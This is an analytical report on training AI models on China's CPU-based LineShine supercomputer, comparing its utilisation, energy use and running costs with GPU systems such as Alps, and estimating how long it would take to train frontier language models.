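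On a GPU system, PyTorch runs on the host processor and queues work for the GPU. It can choose the next routine and reserve memory while the GPU computes. LineShine's CPUs have to do this bookkeeping as well as the computation, and the bookkeeping added 24.2% in overhead. The team cut the overhead to 1.9% by moving the bookkeeping to a separate thread that prepares upcoming operations while the other cores compute. They also set aside some cores for communication.

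### Training on 20,480 nodes

The training run's layout follows the chip's structure. Each cluster runs one process, and the four processes on a die work on the same image through sequence parallelism, each handling a quarter of the tokens. Attention has to compare tokens across all four quarters, so the processes pass data around in a ring through the die's shared memory.

Groups of eight processes, which have to span two dies, were much slower. On 128 nodes, they took about 12.6 seconds per step, compared with 5.3 for the best arrangement in groups of four.

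Groups of four nodes, or 64 processes, also divide the optimizer's data. With Adam, the master weights and running averages for 6.3 billion parameters would take 76 GB, twice the memory of one cluster. Split 64 ways, they need only 1.2 GB per process. Much of the fastest communication stays within a die, and exchanges across the whole machine mostly average gradients.

The 6-billion-parameter model kept 76% of its per-node speed when the team scaled it to 20,480 nodes. The other two models ran on up to 4,096 nodes, where the smaller kept 80% and the larger 70%. Zhang and colleagues tested only weak scaling, because they wanted to cover more images rather than finish a fixed job sooner.

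At full scale, the run used 15.7% of the machine's BF16 peak, and the network accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. If the machine kept 76% of its per-node speed at that scale, utilisation on a few nodes must have been about 21%. The team's "peak" figure of 2.16 exaflop/s, which covers only the forward and backward computation and excludes communication and reading data, is also only 22% of the theoretical maximum.

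That is still much better than an earlier CPU run that Zhang and colleagues list for comparison, which trained a cosmology network on 16,384 of Fugaku's A64FX processors and reached about 2% of peak. That network was far smaller, though, with only seven million parameters.

### How much training did the model get?

Zhang and colleagues measured the speed of 1.54 exaflop/s by running 20 training steps and averaging over the last ten. At that speed a step takes a little over six seconds, so the average covers about a minute of training. This is a reasonable way to measure speed, but it doesn't show how often nodes would fail during a run lasting weeks.

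The team also reports that training on the full machine improved learning. Starting from the same pretrained model, the full machine reached a certain loss in 50 steps, while four nodes had not reached it after more than 5,000. But the full machine has 5,120 times as many nodes, so if each node handled the same amount of data per step, its 50 steps covered about 51 times as much data as the smaller system's 5,000. The result shows that a large machine gets through data quickly, but not that such large batches use the data efficiently.

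Each step used 252 million tokens, far more than the 4 to 20 million typical of large language models. The 50 steps took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of Fugaku-LLM's training compute.

### The same model on LineShine and a GPU-like machine

The second run allows a more direct comparison with accelerators, because its developers used the same model and training framework on two Chinese supercomputers, LineShine and the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). CNIS has 5,632 nodes with eight GPU-like accelerators each. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes the work.

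The model, MatRIS-MoE, predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on each atom. Chemists can calculate these from quantum physics, but a trained model is far faster. The developers collected 473 million examples from previous calculations. The software represents each example as a graph that links neighbouring atoms, and the 3.6 trillion links in the data play much the same role as tokens in a text.

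Like many recent language models, MatRIS-MoE uses attention and a mixture of experts. Its router chooses experts by chemical element, so different experts can specialise in different elements. The largest version has 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.89 billion are active at a time.

Training it differs from training a language model in two ways. A force is the rate at which energy changes as an atom moves, so the software has to differentiate the predicted energy to obtain the forces. Training on the errors in those forces requires differentiating again, which roughly doubles the computation and memory. The model also needs FP32, because small rounding errors could spoil a simulation that relies on it.

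These are the results for the largest version:

| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Processors or accelerators | 40,960 | 45,056 |
| FP32 peak (exaflop/s) | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Speed during training (exaflop/s) | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Share of FP32 peak | 24.4% | 35.5% |
| Speed including start-up (exaflop/s) | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| Weak-scaling efficiency | 90.3% | 93.8% |
| Strong-scaling efficiency | 50.6% | 53.9% |
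| Speed-up from tuning | 5.0× | 2.9× |

Both efficiency figures compare the full machine with an eighth of it. LineShine trained the model 14% faster, but its FP32 peak is 67% higher, so it used a smaller share of that peak.

The figures that include start-up make LineShine look better against CNIS than it would in a long run. Start-up took about 24 minutes on LineShine and 18 on CNIS, but it was a smaller share of LineShine's total because the 1,000 steps took two and a half hours there, compared with 47 minutes on CNIS. LineShine used larger batches, and each step took about 9 seconds instead of 2.8. Over several weeks, start-up would hardly matter on either machine, so the speeds during training are the fairer comparison.

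LineShine scaled almost as well as the GPU-like system. On both machines, using eight times as many nodes with a fixed batch size made training only about four times as fast. The developers attribute this mainly to smaller matrix multiplications on each node and the overhead of averaging gradients across more copies of the model.

LineShine did need more adaptation. PyTorch normally overlaps communication with computation by using streams, which are separate queues of work on a GPU, but its CPU version has no equivalent. The developers instead divided the 38 cores in each cluster, assigning 32 to computation, five to communication and one to the operating system. This leaves 16% of the matrix engines idle, although they still count towards the machine's peak performance.

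They also used the LX2's built-in copying engine to bring matrices into HBM before multiplying them, and to fetch the next layer's data while the current layer was running. This raised memory bandwidth by up to 1.4 times compared with having the cores copy the data.

For language models, the result could easily be reversed, with CNIS training faster than LineShine. An LX2 has nearly twice the FP32 peak of a CNIS accelerator (120.6 teraflop/s against 65.5) but only about half the FP16 peak (240 against 470). The combined 16-bit peak is 21.2 exaflop/s for CNIS and 9.8 for the 40,960 LineShine processors. If each machine kept the same utilisation as in FP32, CNIS would train about three times as fast. Actual utilisation would probably be lower on both, because faster arithmetic makes it harder for memory to keep up.

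The developers fully trained only the smallest version of the model, which has 1.09 billion parameters, 190 million of them active. They cite limited time and computing power as the reason, and used the two larger versions only to measure speed. The small model matched or came close to the best existing models on many chemistry tests, so the training method works. The paper does not specify which of the two machines trained the small model.

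It is also unclear here how large batches affect accuracy. In a test on 1% of the data, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 examples increased the final error in energy by less than 10%. Batches on LineShine reached about 15,000 examples, and the paper gives no comparable result for that size.

### No published language model

LineShine's other published work is mostly scientific simulation. Dongarra counts 14 LineShine submissions for the Gordon Bell supercomputing prizes at the SC26 conference. Three were finalists for the main prize and three for the climate prize. The applications he describes include weather, earthquakes and aircraft design. Only the two discussed above centre on training a large model.

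Several other projects use AI in a supporting role. One weather project combines an AI model of the atmosphere with observations to produce 10,240 parallel forecasts. A drug-discovery project uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to search 10 trillion possible compounds in 22.6 hours.

CerebroSim, by Feng and colleagues, simulates the activity of biological neurons with 100 trillion synapses. It does not train an AI model, though its size might suggest a successor to the "brain-scale" models on Sunway. Another paper from September, *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026), also describes a simulation, in this case of quantum chemistry.

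Chinese state media do not mention language-model training either, though they would have had good reason to publicise it. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) quotes an official who listed "scientific AI and large-model inference" among the machine's uses. After SC26, People's Daily Online's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) reported 22 applications that had each used more than 10 million cores, but named no language model among them. LineShine may still have trained a language model in a run that nobody has announced or that only Chinese-language sources describe.

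LineShine should be able to train an ordinary language model with several billion parameters, since the satellite model is similar enough, although no such run has been published. The batch size would limit how much of the machine the run could use. In the satellite run, each node handled about 12,300 tokens per step. With the same load per node, a batch of 4 million tokens would occupy about 325 nodes, and one of 20 million would occupy about 1,600, or 8% of the nodes used for the satellite model.

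At 21% utilisation, even 325 nodes would sustain about 32 petaflop/s, enough to match Fugaku-LLM's training compute in 11 days. To use many more nodes on the same batch, engineers would have to split each copy of the model further, as the Fugaku team did, which would increase communication.

A mixture-of-experts language model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be a harder test for LineShine than MatRIS-MoE. MatRIS-MoE divides its experts among groups of eight processes, and each group fits in a single LineShine processor. The larger model would need to spread its experts over many nodes and send tokens between them in every layer. Lockwood infers from diagrams of the machine that bandwidth narrows by a factor of 7.67 towards the top of the network, so exchanges between distant nodes could be slow.

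### Running DeepSeek on LineShine

The only published speed for a language model on LineShine is for inference. *China’s LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops With 47,000 CPUs* (Mujtaba) reports that, according to the centre's announcement of the machine, one processor reached 578 tokens per second with DeepSeek, a family of Chinese models.

This figure is hard to interpret without knowing which DeepSeek model the centre used. The family includes small models with 1.5 billion parameters as well as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. V3 would need 671 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter and 336 GB at 4 bits, but an LX2 has only 288 GB in total. The centre either tested a smaller model, compressed a large one very heavily, or divided the combined speed of several processors by their number.

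The number of users matters just as much. To write one token for one user, a processor has to read all the active parameters from memory. For V3 at 8 bits that is 37 GB, which the LX2's DDR could supply only about six times a second. Serving many users is much more efficient, because the processor can use the parameters for several users each time it reads them. So if the model was V3, 578 tokens per second must be a total for many users, each of whom would see a much lower speed.

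Mujtaba's article also doesn't give the number format or text length, or specify whether the 578 tokens include the user's prompt. Models process prompts much faster than they write answers because they can handle all of a prompt's tokens at once. The test may not have used an LX2, since the article describes a pilot system built from Huawei Kunpeng servers.

Some of the article's other details are doubtful. It puts the throughput of the whole system at 100 times that of one processor, which makes little sense for a machine with about 47,000 processors. It also gives 2029 or 2030 as the year LineShine was expected to be ready.

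## How do CPU-based machines compare with GPU clusters in efficiency, energy and cost?

LineShine's fastest 16-bit training run did roughly a tenth as much arithmetic per joule as a comparable run on Nvidia GPUs. Most of the gap comes from the chips, and better software could probably narrow it only by about a factor of two. For scientific simulation the gap is much smaller, and on one common benchmark it disappears. Partly for that reason, three well-known supercomputing researchers have asked whether computers still need GPUs.

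### The runs side by side

The training of Apertus on GPUs is a good comparison. Swiss researchers released this open multilingual language model, which has 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes training it on up to 4,096 of the Alps supercomputer's GH200 modules, each of which combines an Nvidia Hopper GPU with an Arm CPU. Alps serves scientists in many fields, as Fugaku and LineShine do, so it is a closer match to them than a company's AI data centre.

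Coles and colleagues report about 723 tokens per second per GPU but no utilisation. The usual rule gives an estimate:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 723 ≈ 3.04 × 10^14 FLOP/s

That is 304 teraflop/s per GPU, or 31% of Hopper's BF16 peak of 989, assuming the run used BF16. The table compares this with the CPU runs and with BaGuaLu-2, the GPU system from several of the original BaGuaLu researchers.

| Run | Processors | Sustained speed (exaflop/s) | Share of 16-bit peak | Teraflop/s per processor | H100s needed at 40% utilisation |
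|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM (estimate) | 13,824 | 0.021 | 12.5% | 1.5 | 54 |
| BaGuaLu on Sunway | 96,000 | 1.0 | 19% | 10.4 | 2,500 |
| Satellite model on LineShine | 40,960 | 1.54 | 15.7% | 37.6 | 3,900 |
| Apertus on Alps | 4,096 | 1.24 | 31% | 304 | 3,100 |
| BaGuaLu-2 | 12,288 | 2.0 | 35% | 163 | 5,100 |

The Fugaku-LLM row assumes that the final run reached 25% of the FP32 peak, as the team's software had by September 2023. The equivalent would be 21 H100s at 10% of the peak and 107 at 50%. The BaGuaLu row assumes that the team counted only the arithmetic the model requires.

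Alps reached four-fifths of LineShine's speed with a tenth as many processors. Fugaku-LLM's 13,824 nodes probably did the work of about seven GPU servers with eight H100s each.

BaGuaLu-2 is a useful baseline because its GPUs may well be Chinese. Its speed and utilisation imply a 16-bit peak of about 465 teraflop/s per device, close to the 470 of the accelerators in CNIS. CNIS is a Chinese machine that trained the same chemistry model as LineShine. On that model, which needs FP32, LineShine's LX2 was faster than a CNIS accelerator, at 29 teraflop/s against 23. LineShine's disadvantage is therefore specific to the short number formats that language models use.

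The LineShine and Sunway speeds in the table would also be less useful for a language model than they appear, because such speeds depend on very large batches. Coles and colleagues measured scaling to 4,096 GPUs with a fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens, one-fifteenth the size of the batch in LineShine's run.

### LineShine against the H100

The LX2 and the H100 are convenient to compare because they use almost the same power. The LX2 uses 690 W, according to *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026), and the H100 uses 700 W.

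1. The LX2's 16-bit peak is 240 teraflop/s, or 0.35 per watt. The H100's is 989, or 1.41 per watt. On paper, the H100 is about four times as efficient.
2. LineShine sustained 1.54 exaflop/s. An H100 at 40% utilisation sustains 396 teraflop/s, so it would take about 3,900 of them to match it.
3. Those 3,900 H100s would use 2.7 MW. LineShine's 40,960 processors would use 28.3 MW, or ten times as much.

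The tenfold difference in power is the fourfold difference in peak efficiency multiplied by a 2.5-fold difference in utilisation (40% for the H100s against 15.7% for LineShine). Forty per cent is a fairly demanding assumption. At the 31% that Apertus reached, matching LineShine would take about 5,100 H100s, and LineShine's chips would use eight times as much power as the H100s.

Nvidia has released two generations since the H100. The next table takes their speeds from *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory* (Dongarra, 2026). Their power figures come from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), which uses them as assumptions in a cost model. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory.

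| Chip | Power (W) | 16-bit peak (teraflop/s) | 16-bit teraflop/s per watt | FP64 peak (teraflop/s) | FP64 gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LX2 | 690 | 240 | 0.35 | 60 | 87 |
| H200 | 700 | 989 | 1.4 | 67 | 96 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 40 | 40 |
| Rubin | 1,800 | 4,000 | 2.2 | 33 | 18 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin has about the same performance per watt as the B200. It gains more from shorter formats. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), Rubin's 8-bit peak is 17.5 petaflop/s. Per watt, that works out to 28 times the LX2's 16-bit peak.

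Nvidia has reduced its GPUs' FP64 speed, so an LX2 has nearly twice Rubin's FP64 peak. It also uses well under half the power. The LX2 is therefore a respectable chip for simulation by current standards, though far behind for AI.

### Energy use of the whole machine

Memory, networks and other equipment also use power. LineShine drew 42.2 MW during its Linpack run, or about 930 W for each of its 45,360 processors. Dongarra's slides give power under Linpack for most of the leading machines and results on two other benchmarks. Dividing each result by that power gives a rough measure of energy efficiency, in gigaflop per joule:

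| Machine | Main processors | Linpack (FP64) | HPCG (limited by memory) | HPL-MxP (mostly 16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | CPU | 52 | 0.52 | 190 |
| Fugaku | CPU | 15 | 0.54 | 67 |
| El Capitan | GPU | 61 | 0.59 | 560 |
| Frontier | GPU | 55 | 0.57 | 460 |
| Aurora | GPU | 26 | 0.14 | 300 |

The last two columns assume that each machine draws as much power as it does under Linpack, which may be wrong by a fair margin.

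On HPCG, every machine except Aurora is within about 14% of the others. Memory limits the speed on this benchmark, so fast arithmetic circuits hardly matter. On HPL-MxP, El Capitan does three times as much work per joule as LineShine. JUPITER, a German machine with GH200s, almost matches LineShine's HPL-MxP speed. The slides list JUPITER's power as 13.1 MW, but its stated efficiency implies 16.5 MW. Either figure is less than half of LineShine's power.

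The gap in energy efficiency widens again in training. At 930 W per processor, the satellite run on LineShine would have drawn about 38 MW and done 40 gigaflop per joule. Alps drew 7.12 MW under Linpack, or about 660 W for each of its 10,752 GH200s. At that power, Apertus would have done about 460 gigaflop per joule, 11 times as much as the LineShine run. Fugaku-LLM would have done about 8 gigaflop per joule, under the earlier assumption about its speed.

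Processors usually draw less power when many of their arithmetic circuits are idle, so the estimate for LineShine may understate its efficiency. If LineShine used only 60% of its Linpack power during training, Apertus would be about seven times as efficient as LineShine. The new Sunway machine has no TOP500 entry to provide a power figure. To match LineShine's 40 gigaflop per joule, BaGuaLu would have had to run on about 25 MW, or 260 W per node.

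Training Apertus took over 6 million GPU-hours, or about 4 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at 660 W per GPU. The same computation would take about 45 GWh on LineShine at the efficiency of the satellite run, and over 220 GWh on Fugaku at Fugaku-LLM's estimated efficiency.

### Where the gap comes from

Each GPU in the Apertus run did about eight times as much arithmetic per second as each LX2 in the satellite run. The GPU has about four times the peak speed of the LX2, and the Apertus run had about twice the utilisation.

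Only a new processor can raise peak speed. The LX2 already has a matrix engine in every core, so a successor would need larger engines, more cores or a faster clock within a similar power budget.

If LineShine matched the 31% utilisation that Apertus reached, it would sustain about 3 exaflop/s, nearly twice its present speed. Likely causes of its lower utilisation are the small size of the LX2's HBM, which pushes much of the data into slow DDR, and software that programmers have had only a short time to tune. HBM bandwidth is probably not the main obstacle, because the LX2 has far more of it relative to its speed than the H100. The LX2 has 4 TB/s and needs 60 operations per byte to reach peak speed, whereas the H100 has 3.35 TB/s and needs about 295.

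Arm's matrix engines are also slower than the ordinary cores at some operations. On Apple's M4 Pro, *SMEPilot* found that exponentials, which softmax needs, ran about a quarter as fast on the matrix unit as on the ordinary cores. In the same tests, adding eight ordinary-core workers to two matrix-unit workers raised FP16 throughput from 2.92 to 4.27 teraflop/s. The LX2 could gain at most about 25% from combining its vector units and matrix engines, since the vector units are only a quarter as fast.

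**Precision.** None of the published training runs on the three CPUs used an 8-bit or 4-bit format. The LLM-jp team gained a factor of 1.4 from using 8 bits on H100s, and the potential gain is larger on Rubin, whose 8-bit peak is over four times its 16-bit peak. Software can't provide this gain on a processor that lacks fast circuits for these formats, so the gap between CPUs and GPUs will probably grow as more developers train in them.

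The network explains little of the gap, since LineShine kept 76% of its per-node speed at full scale. Alps kept around 80% at 4,096 GPUs, and its test was harder because Coles and colleagues held the batch size fixed as they added GPUs. A language model with a normal batch size could lose much more speed to communication on LineShine than the satellite model did.

### How much engineering did each project need?

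All three CPU projects had to write basic routines that GPU users usually already have. Fugaku probably needed the most preparation, because its deep-learning libraries took years of work before the language-model project began. On Sunway, programmers had to manage each core's memory themselves, and they were still finding large gains three years after BaGuaLu. LineShine's users probably had the easiest job, since they started with PyTorch and a vendor's matrix library, but they still had to rewrite the main kernels.

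Training Apertus wasn't easy either. The core of the project took about eight months, and Coles and colleagues had to fix or work around faults in the Linux kernel, GPU drivers, network software and Nvidia's compiler. One fault let cached files fill the GPUs' memory and crash the run. Another made it almost certain that a large job would fail as it started. But these faults were mostly in the connections between existing software, and the only new GPU kernel they describe was for the model's unusual activation function. They also worked directly with engineers from Nvidia and HPE, which built Alps, and some of their fixes went into software that other GPU users share.

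### Prices and running costs

Japan budgeted about 130 billion yen to develop and build Fugaku, including the design of its processor. Prices for LineShine and the new Sunway machine do not seem to be public, so the costs of building CPU and GPU machines can't be compared directly.

It is possible to compare the cost of running a machine that already exists with the cost of buying new GPUs. Matsuoka's model prices a GB300, a current Nvidia accelerator, at $55,000 in 2026. He adds half as much again for the rest of the system, spreads the total over four years and assumes electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, with 30% extra for cooling and other overheads. This gives the following cost per GPU-hour:

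| | New GPU | GPU already paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $2.35 | $0 |
| Electricity | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Staff, network and maintenance | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total | $2.75 | $0.40 |

The purchase price makes up most of the hourly cost of a new GPU, so once someone has bought it, an extra hour costs only about a seventh as much. The same reasoning applies to a national supercomputer, which the government has already paid for whether or not anyone trains a language model on it.

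Leaving out the purchase price can therefore produce an apparent saving as large as the sixfold one Zheng Weimin promised on Chinese supercomputers, even if the two machines are equally efficient. His estimate is weak evidence on whether CPUs are a cheap way to train.

High electricity use can also cancel the cost advantage of a machine that is already paid for. At Matsuoka's electricity price and overheads, LineShine's satellite run would cost about $4,000 an hour in electricity alone. If a GB300 has the same 16-bit peak as a B200 and runs at 40% utilisation, 1,700 of them would match LineShine's speed for about $4,700 an hour, including hardware. At the 21% utilisation that the Beam developers reached on Nvidia's B300, matching that speed would cost about $9,000 an hour.

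So even if LineShine's hardware is free to its users, training on it might save between about 15% and a little over half, before counting staff and maintenance. The result is worse for Fugaku. Electricity for Fugaku-LLM's nodes would cost about $270 an hour at the same price, compared with about $65 for new GB300s doing the same work. GB300s were not an option for the Fugaku-LLM team in 2023, nor are they for a buyer who cannot get them.

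Besides adding to the electricity bill, a training run on a busy machine takes time away from other users. Coles and colleagues say that other high-priority work sometimes occupied most of Alps during the Apertus project. A centre with idle nodes can offer them cheaply, but one with a long queue of climate and engineering jobs has to give up some of those jobs.

Prices could also shift in favour of new Chinese CPU machines. Matsuoka estimates that memory makes up 40% to 50% of an accelerator's component costs, and memory prices rose steeply in 2026. He argues that the LX2's domestic HBM protects its makers from the global shortage, though the cost of making that HBM is not public.

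### "Do We Still Need GPUs?"

Jack Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka circulated a short paper, *Do We Still Need GPUs?*, in June 2026, the month LineShine first topped the TOP500. An extended version followed in July, with evidence from the A64FX and the LX2. Dongarra has kept rankings of computer speed since the 1970s, Hoefler also co-wrote the paper on training Apertus, and Matsuoka works at the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku.

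Matsuoka describes the design they favour as a general-purpose CPU with matrix engines, HBM inside the package and a larger DDR memory outside it. The LX2 closely matches this description. He writes that LineShine is the first large national machine of this kind to lead the TOP500.

The main attraction of CPU-based machines is that one processor can handle both simulation and AI. In reporting the case for LineShine's design, Xinhua lists three drawbacks of combining CPUs with GPUs: moving data between them adds overhead, programming them is complicated, and some of the hardware sits idle. A program that alternates between a simulation and a neural network could benefit considerably from running both on the same processor. Language-model training benefits much less, because nearly all of its work can stay on the GPU.

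Fugaku is good evidence that CPU-based machines can compete with GPU machines on work limited by memory. It reached 16.0 petaflop/s on HPCG, close to El Capitan's 17.4, although El Capitan is four times as fast on Linpack. When Fugaku was new, Lockwood (2020), in *Exascale's long shadow and the HPC being left behind*, called it fair to ask whether a machine built on power-inefficient, low-throughput technology could count as a leading supercomputer. On HPCG, Fugaku is still about as energy-efficient as GPU machines that are much newer, so the criticism does not apply equally to all scientific computing.

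LineShine's results extend the case to dense FP64 arithmetic. It does 3.5 times as much Linpack work per joule as Fugaku, a large improvement for CPU-based machines in six years, and El Capitan is only 17% more efficient than LineShine. These results make it hard to defend a general claim that CPUs waste energy.

### Objections from scientific computing

LineShine's Linpack efficiency depends on its matrix engines, which many simulations can't use. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) examined 11 applications and benchmarks and found that ten had no dominant FP64 matrix multiplication. Those ten depend mainly on vector arithmetic, where an LX2 has only about 15 teraflop/s, less than half of Rubin's 33. Per watt, the LX2 is still slightly ahead of Rubin, but the B200 does nearly twice as much as the LX2.

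The paper agrees with supporters of CPUs that science needs fast FP64 hardware, but it recommends accelerators designed for science, such as AMD's MI430X, which keeps much of its FP64 speed and can also run AI. If such chips remain available, scientists unhappy with AI-focused GPUs do not have to give up GPUs altogether.

*FP8 is All You Need* goes further and argues that science does not need much FP64 hardware. It relies on the Ozaki scheme, which splits each long number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on fast low-precision circuits and adds the results. Rubin is about 530 times as fast in FP8 as in FP64, so emulation could be faster even if each FP64 multiplication took a hundred FP8 ones. But the scheme speeds up matrix multiplication, and most of the 11 programs do little of that.

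Matsuoka himself, with Domke and colleagues, doubted the value of matrix engines for supercomputers in 2021. The growth of AI since then is a good reason to reconsider, but it also makes the case for CPUs with matrix engines depend heavily on how well these CPUs run AI.

### Does the argument cover AI?

The argument for CPUs is more convincing for running language models than for training them, because running them depends more on memory bandwidth, and the LX2 has about 20% more bandwidth than the H100. Rubin, at 22 TB/s, has roughly twice the LX2's bandwidth per watt, a much smaller lead than it has in arithmetic.

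Memory capacity is a bigger problem. Matsuoka estimates that a 744-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs about 750 GB of fast memory, roughly the capacity of ten H100s or three GB300s. Holding the model in HBM would take 24 LX2s. Spreading it over so many processors adds communication, and keeping part of it in DDR would make the model run much slower. Matsuoka accepts that LineShine is "not yet evidence of superior AI-inference economics".

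The case for CPU-based machines is weakest for large-scale pretraining, which depends on 16-bit or shorter matrix arithmetic, where GPUs have their largest lead. Matsuoka acknowledges that LineShine is a few years behind on measures relevant to AI. He points out that switching from FP64 to mixed precision makes it only 3.6 times as fast, compared with 9 to 11 times for American GPU machines. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses B200s, becomes 24 times as fast. It has 6% of LineShine's speed on the FP64 Linpack benchmark but 42% on the mixed-precision HPL-MxP benchmark.

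Supporters of CPUs also seem to have a different goal. In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon (2026) call for scientific computers that produce the same validated results as frontier AI data centres with about a hundredth of the energy. They want to measure energy per trustworthy result, which may favour a better algorithm over a faster chip. Training a language model of a given size leaves less room to save energy through better algorithms, because the developer has already decided how much matrix multiplication to do.

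RIKEN's decision to put GPUs in FugakuNEXT is consistent with this narrower reading. Matsuoka advises Japan to concentrate on running open models efficiently and to buy selective access to the best closed ones. He thinks this would capture most of the economic value without the expense of frontier-scale training.

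## How long would a frontier model take on a CPU-based supercomputer?

At the speed of its satellite run, LineShine would take about ten years to do the arithmetic used to train Grok 4, the model with the largest public estimate of training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model, would take about 73 days. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the machine sustains a speed measured over about a minute and does no other work.

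### The compute behind recent models

Most leading companies no longer publish the size of their models, so outsiders have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, multiplies parameters by tokens where it knows both. Otherwise it estimates compute from the hardware and length of the training run, or from benchmark scores. When it tried the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

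Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish enough for a direct calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the Pro model:

C = 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The same rule gives about 3.0 × 10^24 operations for the model in *Kimi K2* (2025), which has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a smaller American model.

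Each time in the table is a total divided by a sustained speed. The speeds for Sunway and LineShine are measured. Fugaku has no measured speed, so its column uses an assumed 25% of FP32 peak across all 158,976 nodes. At 10%, training on Fugaku would take two and a half times as long, and at 50% it would take half as long.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Whole Fugaku (0.244 exaflop/s) | New Sunway machine (1 exaflop/s) | LineShine (1.54 exaflop/s) |
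|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 63 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 141 days | 34 days | 22 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 156 days | 38 days | 25 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 years | 112 days | 73 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.7 years | 243 days | 158 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.9 years | 1.2 years | 286 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 19 years | 4.8 years | 3.1 years |
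| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 65 years | 16 years | 10 years |

Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch's summary of its research, which also reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and one more year of growth at that rate would put the largest run at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 51 years on LineShine. This is an extrapolation, and the newest models could have used much less compute.

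Training runs too large to be practical on LineShine are also becoming common. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Each would take more than two years to train on LineShine.

However, a model can come fairly close to the frontier with much less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 2% as much compute to train as Grok 4, yet its developers estimated that its reasoning was only three to six months behind the best closed models they tested. The leading Chinese models are also getting larger. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so if it was trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take LineShine about five months.

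### When a run is too long to start

A ten-year run would make no sense even on a machine that never broke down, because training methods would improve so much in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile run from trends in algorithms, hardware and budgets. A simplified version of this estimate, for a machine whose hardware stays the same, needs only the trend in algorithms.

Suppose a run would take T years if it started today, and that better methods make training *g* times as efficient each year. Waiting for a short time *t* shortens the run by about T × ln(*g*) × *t*. Waiting therefore gives an earlier finish whenever T × ln(*g*) is greater than 1, or

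T > 1 / ln(*g*)

The limit is about 17 months if efficiency doubles every year and 11 months if it triples. A year is a reasonable round figure. In that time, LineShine could perform 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the Sunway machine 3.2 × 10^25 and Fugaku 7.7 × 10^24. The most training compute LineShine could practically provide is therefore a little more than Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, used and about a tenth of what Grok 4 used.

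### Better software, more machines and shorter numbers

Three changes could raise that ceiling. The table applies them to LineShine, first separately and then together.

| Assumption | Sustained speed (exaflop/s) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.54 | 73 days | 158 days | 10.3 years |
| 8-bit training, 1.4 times as fast | 2.2 | 52 days | 113 days | 7.3 years |
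| Utilisation doubled | 3.1 | 36 days | 79 days | 5.1 years |
| Ten machines | 15.4 | 7 days | 16 days | 1.0 year |
| All three | 43 | 3 days | 6 days | 134 days |

Doubling utilisation would raise it to 31%, which is plausible, since the five GPU language-model runs that Zhang and colleagues list for comparison reached between 23% and 55%. But even if software kept every matrix engine on all 22,680 nodes busy all the time, LineShine would still need about a year and a half to train Grok 4.

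The gain from 8-bit training is harder to predict. The 1.4 in the table is the LLM-jp team's gain on H100s. The LX2's potential gain is larger, because its peak for 8-bit integers (INT8) is 960 trillion operations per second, four times its BF16 peak. But 8-bit training on GPUs usually uses a floating-point format, which can represent both very small and fairly large numbers. INT8's 256 values are evenly spaced, so a small gradient next to a large one can round to zero. To prevent this, the software has to rescale numbers in small groups, which takes extra work.

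Faster matrix arithmetic also doesn't speed up the other operations. If matrix multiplication takes half the time of each training step, making it four times as fast makes the whole step only 1.6 times as fast.

Building more machines gives the largest gain but also costs the most. Ten LineShines would draw about 420 MW under Linpack. Training Grok 4 in 100 days at the measured speed would take 38 LineShines and about 1.6 GW.

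The machines would also have to work on the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, so its 16-bit gradients take up 3.2 TB. Sending them once between two sites over a link of one terabit per second would take 26 seconds, but two LineShines could process one of the model's largest batches in nine seconds. The sites would therefore need a much faster link, or a training method that exchanges updates less often.

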